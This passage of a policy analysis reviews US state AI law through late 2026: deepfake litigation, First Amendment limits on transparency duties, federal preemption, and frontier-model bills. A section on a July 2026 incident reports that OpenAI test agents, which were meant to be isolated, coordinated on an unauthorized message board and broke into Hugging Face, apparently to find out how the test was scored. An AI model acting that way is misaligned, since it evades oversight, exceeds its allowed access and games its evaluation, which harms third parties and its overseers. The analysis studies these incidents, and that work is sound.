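| California AB 2839, election deepfakes | Christopher Kohls, the Babylon Bee, Kelly Chang Rickert | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional | Permanently blocked since August 2025 |
| California AB 2655, removal by platforms | The same three, X Corp. and other platforms | Preemption by Section 230 | Federal law overrides it | State may not enforce it against platforms |
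| Hawaii Act 191, election deepfakes | The Babylon Bee, Dawn O'Brien | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional | Permanently blocked; state settled in May 2026 |
| Montana SB 25, election deepfakes | Accountability in State Government, Dan Bartel | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional | Blocked for the plaintiffs only |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | Kohls, Mary Franson | Standing and delay | No injunction | In force |
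| Minnesota nudification ban | xAI | Need for emergency relief | Trial judge refused it; appeals court granted it | On hold since October 2, 2026 |
| California AB 2013, training data | xAI | Test for commercial speech | No injunction | In force; appeal filed |

### California's losses in *Kohls v. Bonta*

Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan". In July 2024 he posted an AI-generated video in which Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to say things she had never said. He labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without mentioning that it was one. Newsom responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Kohls sued on September 17, 2024, the day Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. The satire site The Babylon Bee and humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the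 case.

Judge John Mendez explained his final decision on AB 2839 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). The law covered only certain political topics, and it punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. On his reading, a supporter could post a fake video of a candidate rescuing a child, but an opponent could not post one of the candidate walking past the child. The law also set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for Kohls.

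Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, which satisfied the first half of the test. He cited the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home from the 2024 primary.

California failed the second half because AB 2839 restricted more speech than necessary. People harmed by a fake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Mendez suggested the state could have banned only lies about when and where to vote, or only fakes that actually interfere with voters. It could also have let only harmed candidates sue. Instead, the law let anyone who received a fake sue over it, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Mendez said this "allows almost anyone to act as a censorship czar".

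California's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct. The challengers' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checks on X and the chatbot Grok were already correcting them. These alternatives look weak against a fake that appears the day before a vote, since the correction may reach people after they have voted. But under strict scrutiny the state had to prove that milder measures would fail, and Mendez found it had not explored them.

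Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on different grounds, finding in August 2025 that Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, preempted it. The state then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, according to the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). Because of that agreement, Mendez never decided whether the law violated the First Amendment. The law applied only to large platforms, so California has little or nothing left to enforce. The agreement would end if the state appealed and won.

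### Why labels did not save the laws

Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited recklessly distributing a deceptive deepfake in disregard of the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters" unless the deepfake carried a clearly visible disclaimer (statute quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). A first violation could bring a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, according to The Federalist (2026).

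One of the challengers, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI-generated images of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green. Another image would show Green holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels", according to *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026). Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for O'Brien and the Babylon Bee on January 30, 2026, writing that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke".

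Label requirements had two legal problems. A law that forbids speech based on its content but permits it with a label faces strict scrutiny, just as a ban does. The label is also compelled speech, because it forces people to add words they would rather leave out. AB 2839 also had the second problem because it allowed satire only with a prominent label. Mendez had already found in October 2024 that this requirement probably compelled speech unlawfully.

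Park agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, but she thought the state could serve it in less restrictive ways. According to Calvert, these included crowdsourced fact-checking, public education, official corrections and a database of deceptive media. She also objected that the law punished the risk of harm rather than actual harm. Officials would have to guess which deepfakes might change votes, and their own politics could influence those guesses.

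Before Hawaii passed the law, the Motion Picture Association asked legislators to exempt parody and satire, and the state's public defender also criticized the bill, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Hawaii court blocks state's satire censorship law* (2026). The legislators did not add the exemption. In May 2026 the state settled and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's timeline of the case.

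Montana's case arose from campaign flyers sent by Accountability in State Government, a political committee, with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026.

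Judge Susan Watters granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction on September 16, allowing them to run the ads they had planned for the general election, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. She found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and probably failed strict scrutiny. But she protected only the plaintiffs, citing *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that limits injunctions that reach beyond the people who sued. Another committee that mailed the same flyer could still face a complaint.

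### Deepfake laws still in force

Minnesota's election deepfake law is stricter than Hawaii's, but it remains in force. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video without a label. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled against them in February 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, and Chief Judge Steven Colloton noted in the court's opinion, *Kohls v. Ellison*, that she had voted for the law herself (Colloton, 2026).

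Kohls lost for lack of standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. The statute covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he labels his videos as parody. Minnesota's prohibition may therefore work partly like a disclosure rule. After this ruling, the campaign volunteer who posts a fake confession with a spoken AI notice would have a better defense there, although an AI notice makes it less clear than a parody label does that the candidate never said the words. In March 2026, the challengers asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. They can still pursue their constitutional claims before the trial judge.

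California is still one of the 31 states with an election deepfake law, because the court orders left in place AB 2355, its labeling rule for political committees. Most of the other laws have survived because nobody has obtained a ruling against them. Trial judges decided the California, Hawaii and Montana cases, and their rulings do not bind judges elsewhere. A challenger also needs standing, money and good timing. No judge in these cases upheld an election deepfake law on its merits, so the remaining laws' survival so far is poor evidence that they are constitutional.

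Legislators have continued to pass such laws anyway. A Vermont Senate committee considering a deepfake bill had a copy of Mendez's ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), among its January 2026 papers, and Vermont enacted its first law on the subject that year. Maryland adopted an outright prohibition in 2026. Its law exempts satire without requiring a label, lets only the state enforce the prohibition, and requires prosecutors to prove harm or an intent to cause it. Each of these features addresses an objection Mendez raised to AB 2839. Maryland's legislators may have had other reasons for them, but the law will be harder to challenge in court than California's was.

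### *xAI v. Ellison* and the makers of AI tools

Minnesota's nudification ban is a better guide than the election cases to how courts might treat direct limits on AI developers. The ban applies to the companies whose tools make fakes, while the election cases concern people who distribute them.

Elon Musk's xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before Minnesota's nudify ban took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech based on its content and also covers lawful images. The company conceded that Minnesota had a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. MPR News reports that xAI said its image generator, Grok Imagine, already has "rigorous protections" against making them. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

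The Minnesota Attorney General replied that the state was regulating a tool, not anyone's speech. The state argued that users decide what to make with Grok Imagine, so any speech is theirs, and that xAI could switch off the feature without giving up any message of its own. The state's brief cited a federal appeals court ruling that compared selling software for breaking copyright locks to selling lock picks. Another court had held that computer code for 3D-printing guns was not expressive. If Minnesota is right, strict scrutiny does not apply, and the state would not have to prove that it chose the least restrictive method.

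Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban on September 4. He thought xAI had waited too long and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claims. The Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold on October 2 while the case continues. Eight months earlier, the same court had ruled against Franson because of her delay, but she had waited 16 months, while xAI had waited less than three.

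The frontier bill SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model based on what people could do with it, such as make a weapon, rather than on any opinion it expressed. A court that accepted Minnesota's argument about tools could treat such a prohibition as an ordinary product safety rule, while a court that considered an AI system's output protected speech might examine it much more strictly. Unlike a transparency duty, a conditional prohibition like this does not force a company to say anything.

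### Whether transparency duties are safer

Courts use three tests for laws that make companies disclose information, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech that a law restricts or compels because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
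| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

Courts usually strike down speech laws under strict scrutiny and uphold them under the most lenient test. Deepfake labeling rules get strict scrutiny because the labels go on political speech. There is a stronger case for applying a less demanding test to rules that make developers describe their own products.

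The strongest precedent for objecting to the frontier laws is a 2024 ruling on California's AB 587, which required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision and applied strict scrutiny. The judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing policies. But AB 587 also required them to report on hate speech, racism, misinformation and other categories the state had chosen, which meant taking positions on fiercely debated subjects.

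The Ninth Circuit came even closer to the subject of the frontier laws in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), decided on August 16. The case concerned a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children and how they would reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to assess a risk, explain how they will reduce it and publish a summary of the results.

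There are good arguments against this comparison. Reporting on content harmful to children requires a company to judge other people's speech and can encourage censorship, while reporting on whether a model helps make a biological weapon does neither. SB 53 also lets each company write its own safety framework, so publishing it is closer to disclosing existing policies, which the Ninth Circuit thought a state could require. And the reports describe a product that customers can choose whether to buy.

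The "uncontroversial" requirement is a harder problem for the states. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation in 2019 despite scientific disagreement about the danger. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and the chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI. A company that has to publish test results is reporting facts, but having to assess how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster is closer to giving an opinion.

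The most direct test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it on March 4, 2026. He reasoned that the required disclosures help customers compare AI models and so count as commercial speech (also described in The Volokh Conspiracy). He rejected xAI's claim that the law's real purpose was to root out bias, because bias came up only in a supporter's testimony, not in the statute.

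Bernal nevertheless used *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court had applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether California had required more disclosure than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. He applied this much scrutiny even though the law required only a summary of training data, which Wiener's colleagues had already reduced to general terms.

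xAI appealed. In July 2026 California told the Ninth Circuit that the required information was "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large developers control information about their systems that the public needs. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision by the end of 2026.

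A ruling for xAI would threaten SB 53 more than a ruling for California would protect it. A requirement to disclose facts about training data is easier to defend than a requirement to publish risk assessments, so if courts strike down the first, they will probably strike down the second too. If they uphold the first, a court could still object that risk assessments call for opinions. SB 53's whistleblower protections are safer because they regulate how a company treats its employees.

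### The moratorium vote and the executive order

Federal law can also override state laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium, which the House had set at ten years, would have threatened both use restrictions and frontier-model laws.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws also become ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order requires the Commerce Department to identify such laws, specifically including those that may compel developers to disclose information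 in violation of the First Amendment, so states could not avoid scrutiny by choosing transparency requirements.

The order directs officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state rules but leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, and the government's own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions do not include election deepfakes or biometric data. They apply only to the proposed bill and do not limit the lawsuits that the Justice Department may bring or join. The department supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, even though the state had defended the ban partly as a way to protect children from sexual abuse images.

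An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right on the basic principle, because preemption requires a valid federal law or a regulation based on one. The case against AB 2655, for example, succeeded because Congress had passed Section 230 in 1996.

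Other federal agencies have tried to find a basis for overriding state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The proposal names Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination," which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

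### Where the federal suits and bills stand

xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits probably added to the pressure to replace the act, but they may not have been the main cause, because the legislature had already reopened it once.

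By late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law. By then, the Justice Department had also formed a task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

The leading proposal in Congress is still the one from Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have suspended state laws for three years and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360. It would thus have replaced state transparency duties with federal ones.

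Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more specific. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. Most deepfake labeling laws and biometric consent rules would therefore probably survive, but states would lose much of their power over frontier developers.

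The bill may change before it gets a vote. On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed making it a federal minimum, so that states could keep more protective laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of this version. It would allow the stricter rules that Newsom's administration recommended in November, although someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

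### Whether legal risk led drafters to choose disclosure

Legal risk influenced some decisions about deepfakes. Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana cited the First Amendment when he vetoed two bills in 2024, and Vermont's senators had the California ruling in their files. There is no comparable public evidence for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither Newsom's messages on SB 1047 and SB 53 nor Hochul's stated reasons for amending the RAISE Act mention compelled speech.

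The dates also make this explanation less likely. Both Ninth Circuit rulings against compelled reports came in 2024, before Wiener introduced SB 53. A drafter mainly worried about the First Amendment would have seen them as a reason not to require published risk assessments. The ruling against AB 2839 concerned political speech, which no frontier bill regulated.

The timing does not support fear of preemption as an explanation either. New York's legislature passed its conditional prohibition on June 12, 2025, while the federal moratorium was still before the Senate. The Senate rejected the moratorium on July 1, and California legislators then strengthened SB 53 by adding a duty to publish safety frameworks, which was not in the bill as of July 2. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order.

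Federal policy may have influenced the governors in a milder way. Newsom asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any future federal standards, and Hochul insisted on wording close to California's, which weakens the complaint that companies face a different law in every state. Lawyers may also have advised the governors privately. But legal risk would at most explain why the two states wanted similar laws, not why they gave up a prohibition that may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than the public reporting requirements that replaced it.

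## Comparisons across states and over time

In June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, but only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, so a use restriction does not automatically lead to a frontier law. It could still make one easier to pass, or give politicians an excuse not to pass one. Two comparisons help to test these possibilities. The first is among the states, and the second is of California before and after July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

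### How an early law could help or hinder a later one

Working on early AI laws could prepare people to write later ones. A legislator who has worked on one AI bill already knows the experts and the lobbyists, and has probably seen a definition prove unworkable in committee. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote bills on automated discrimination and companion chatbots before she introduced one on frontier models.

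Early laws may also accustom voters and companies to regulation, and they supply wording that later laws can copy. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the first choices California makes in carrying out SB 53 "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". If first choices have such lasting effects within one law, they might also affect later laws.

The rival argument is that narrow laws take the place of broad ones. Legislatures have little time, and few voters know which AI bill did what. A governor who has just signed several deepfake bills can claim to have acted on AI, which makes it easier to veto a harder bill. Some opponents of SB 1047 proposed this substitution. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Coursera, called for California to target deepfake pornography instead. OpenAI also named deepfakes as a suitable subject for states, and Newsom cited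 narrower laws in his veto message.

A ban on fake nudes doesn't stop someone from using a model to make a weapon, so the two kinds of law can be political alternatives but don't prevent the same harms. Ng's proposal is evidence that opponents offered use restrictions as an alternative, but it doesn't show that the offer changed any legislator's vote.

Frontier laws should appear mainly in states that already had use restrictions if those earlier laws help frontier laws pass, and mainly in states without them if the earlier laws act as substitutes.

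### Which states have which laws

The table uses Public Citizen's list of election deepfake laws as of June 2026, and counts only laws dedicated to biometric data:

| Election deepfake law | Biometric law | Frontier law | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | California, New York |
| No | Yes | Yes | Illinois |
| Yes | Yes | No | Texas, Washington |
| Yes | No | No | 27 others, including Colorado, Louisiana, Maryland and Minnesota |
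| No | No | No | 18 others, including Georgia, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Missouri |

The map supports neither prediction. Two of the three frontier states have election deepfake laws, but so do 62% of all states. Three states picked at random would include an average of 1.9 with such laws, so the overlap is about what chance would produce. The overlap with biometric laws is larger than expected by chance, but not remarkable. Only three states have a biometric law, and three states picked at random would include at least one of them about 17% of the time.

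In 2024, party control was a better predictor of which states would pass frontier laws than their records on deepfakes. Democrats fully controlled about 15 states in this period, and all three frontier laws come from that group. Three states picked at random would all come from that group only 2% to 3% of the time. Still, three cases can't settle the question, especially since New York and Illinois borrowed from California.

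Texas is the most obvious exception to the idea that early laws help a state pass a frontier law. It was among the first states to restrict both biometrics and election deepfakes, but it has no frontier law. One reason may be that the Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and has not held one since Newsom signed SB 53. Republicans also control the state, and no Republican-controlled state has passed a frontier law.

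By 2023, Washington had laws on biometrics, police face recognition and election deepfakes. Democrats control its government, its legislature meets every year, and Microsoft is based there. Yet it was not among the first states to pass a frontier-model law, which suggests that experience with use restrictions is not enough to produce one.

The frontier bills that stalled don't show a clear pattern either. Massachusetts legislators were debating one in July 2026, although the state's only election deepfake law had expired after three months and it has no dedicated biometric law. California's election deepfake laws may have substituted for a frontier law, but only for a year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 within two weeks of signing three laws on election deepfakes, which the state had already restricted five years earlier. He signed SB 53 a year later, when those laws were still on the books, though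 partly blocked in court.

### What Illinois copied

Illinois has the country's toughest biometric law, and in July 2026 Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the first frontier-model law to require outside audits. At first glance, the state seems to be the best example of an early law helping a later one.

Illinois's SB 315 borrows from the California and New York frontier-model laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue test, and its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to theirs. Illinois's emergency management agency will administer the law in consultation with the attorney general. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's rewritten RAISE Act, and the audits begin a year later.

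Illinois's SB 315 lacks the private right of action that is the best-known feature of the state's biometric act. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These maximums match New York's. Under the biometric act, an Illinois employer that recklessly scans the fingerprints of 200 workers without written releases can owe $1 million, the same as the maximum for a frontier developer's first violation.

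The biometric act may have made legislators wary of including a right to sue in SB 315. They had cut the act's damages two years earlier because the possible awards had grown so large, and a right to sue could have lost the frontier bill the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, experience with a use restriction made the later law weaker.

The audit requirement that Illinois enacted also has closer precedents in California's SB 1047 and an earlier draft of SB 53, but California failed to enact it both times.

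The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52–5 on May 22, 2026, and the House 110–0 on May 27, according to AnIntent, a website that credits the figures to NBC News. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) also reports that the House vote was unanimous. No House Republican voted against the bill, which suggests that party control affects which bills reach the floor more than how members vote on them. Legislators passed the bill, which goes beyond transparency requirements, about two months before the July break-in.

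Dougherty reports that Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "essentially a national framework". A large developer that already complies in California has little new to do in Illinois apart from the audit, so it has less reason to oppose the law. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring both later frameworks. SB 53 is therefore the clearest case of an early law making a later one easier to pass.

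### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Ziosi presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may lock in bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious danger by waiting. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that legislators could write better laws later. Its first year is therefore best judged by how much the state and the public learned.

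Companies at least had to publish safety frameworks. In December 2025, before the law took effect, Anthropic released a framework written for it. But developers write these documents themselves. Moses complains that companies' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important facts, such as copies of a model running without permission. California has yet to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which Ziosi lists among the main choices the state still faces.

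Outsiders know even less about incident reports. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the reporting threshold. Companies volunteered most of what the public knows about models escaping control.

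White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the attorney general's office is monitoring whether developers comply with SB 53, but mentions no fine under the law. A year without fines could mean that companies complied, or that the law requires little that a company could fail to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that can carry out a series of actions on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems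 to have been to find out how the test was scored.

This was close to what legislators who wrote frontier bills had been warning about, yet OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53. The law makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a computer break-in normally does not. The law's rule on deceptive models does not require injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The agents were in a test of hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies.

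The law thus had a gap where it was supposed to be most useful. Legislators could have foreseen this, because an Assembly committee pointed out in 2025 that some incidents would count only if they caused actual harm.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). White reports the claim that OpenAI did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing, and describes the monitoring of SB 53 as a separate effort. Bonta generally holds that existing laws also apply to new technology.

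SB 53 lacks SB 1047's provision for damages, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta is now trying to hold a developer responsible in court. If he wins, legislators may see less need for a special liability rule. If he loses because no existing law fits, they will be able to cite the lawsuit as a reason to pass one.

### Auditors, an executive order and a state report

California signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but they were not a response to the break-in. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2025), one of them, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, dates from February 21, 2025, and passed a committee 10–0 that April. Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, reported in June 2026 that McNerney was working with AB 1405's author on the two bills. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a more ambitious proposal, a ballot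 measure that would have created an independent state commission to regulate frontier AI companies.

SB 813 and AB 1405 set up a system for AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. Under SB 813, a developer sued over harm from its AI can cite an earlier audit, though Moses explains that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The state must set its criteria for recognizing auditors by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 requires auditors to register and meet standards of independence starting in 2029. Connecticut and Virginia already had comparable laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

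The day after he signed these laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots for children. According to WilmerHale, SB 1119 does require independent audits, and it lets an injured child or a parent sue. WilmerHale found no other bill that session with a similar right to sue. California therefore still regulated one use of AI more strictly than the development of the most capable models.

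The session as a whole is also evidence against substitution. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes measures covering employers, advertisers, healthcare providers and attorneys, among others. One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated system's decision. Newsom signed it on September 30, and he remained willing to regulate frontier developers despite all this other legislation.

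On September 18, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, telling state agencies to speed up the two audit laws and, by November 16, to recommend rules on compulsory verification, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdown and incident reporting. He acted after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in was thus one of several incidents behind the order.

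The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The report adds many practical details to the shutdown powers and safety standards that Newsom announced on November 18. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licenses. It might also assign auditors to developers, because an auditor chosen by its client has reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

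According to Lost Coast Outpost, the report also recommends that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and show that they can shut their models down. It recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Much of this would restore provisions that legislators dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53.

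Companies have also partly changed their positions. Anthropic asked for the 15-day deadline in 2024. Now its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, says the company is encouraged that the report advances discussion of independent evaluation. Cuéllar helped lead California's expert group in 2025, before he joined Anthropic.

The California governor's announcement also lists the state's existing AI laws, including those on deepfakes, fraud and companion chatbots, alongside a request for stricter frontier rules. Newsom used a similar list in his 2024 veto message to show that he was already regulating AI. Since he cited use restrictions in support of both the veto and the request, his mentioning them is weak evidence that they caused either one.

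### The bills of December 7, 2026

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of their new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Four of them, AB 1, SB 11, SB 13 and SB 27, would regulate frontier developers much more directly than SB 53 does. None has passed, and the session does not begin in earnest until January 4, 2027.

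AB 1, from Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would embed evaluators in large frontier developers, and the state would assign them so that a company could not pick a friendly one. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

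| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | State report (November 2026) | AB 1 as introduced (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on release | Conditional prohibition | None | State safety standards and independent testing | Risk assessment before internal use and release |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | None | Compulsory, perhaps by state-assigned auditors | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
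| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours | 24 hours; 1 hour if lives are in imminent danger |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down a model | None | The same, plus state power to order a shutdown | Emergency orders |

AB 1 would also cover more developers. It lowers the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the bill in *RTFB* (2026). Ten thousand chips that need nearly four months to reach the old threshold would reach the new one in about 12 days.

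AB 1 would base the heavier duties on spending instead of revenue. They would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. A company with $400 million in revenue that spends $200 million on training one model avoids SB 53's heavier duties but would face AB 1's. New York's legislators wanted a similar spending test in the RAISE Act but failed to keep it.

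SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further still by limiting the computing power that developers can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to White, frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would check the reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter.

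The cap applies to a share of a company's computing power, so the amount the company can use for AI research grows as it adds chips. If the cap were 20%, a developer with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for AI research. After buying another million, it could use 400,000. That may be why the bill has other restrictions and requirements. Mowshowitz lists minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before a developer can use a new model for AI research, and possible limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance.

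Two other Senate bills address similar risks. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and SB 13 probably builds on AB 1, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) appears to describe the same two bills, which together would temporarily halt self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans.

Unlike the conditional prohibitions of 2024 and 2025, a moratorium would not require anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous. That makes it easier to apply, but harder to justify, because it would also stop developers whose self-improving systems were safe.

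California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, so even a bill that passed quickly and was signed in the fall of 2027 would not apply until 2028. Moses points out that legislators can avoid this delay with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. A new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign the bill. He has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

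### What best explains the new bills

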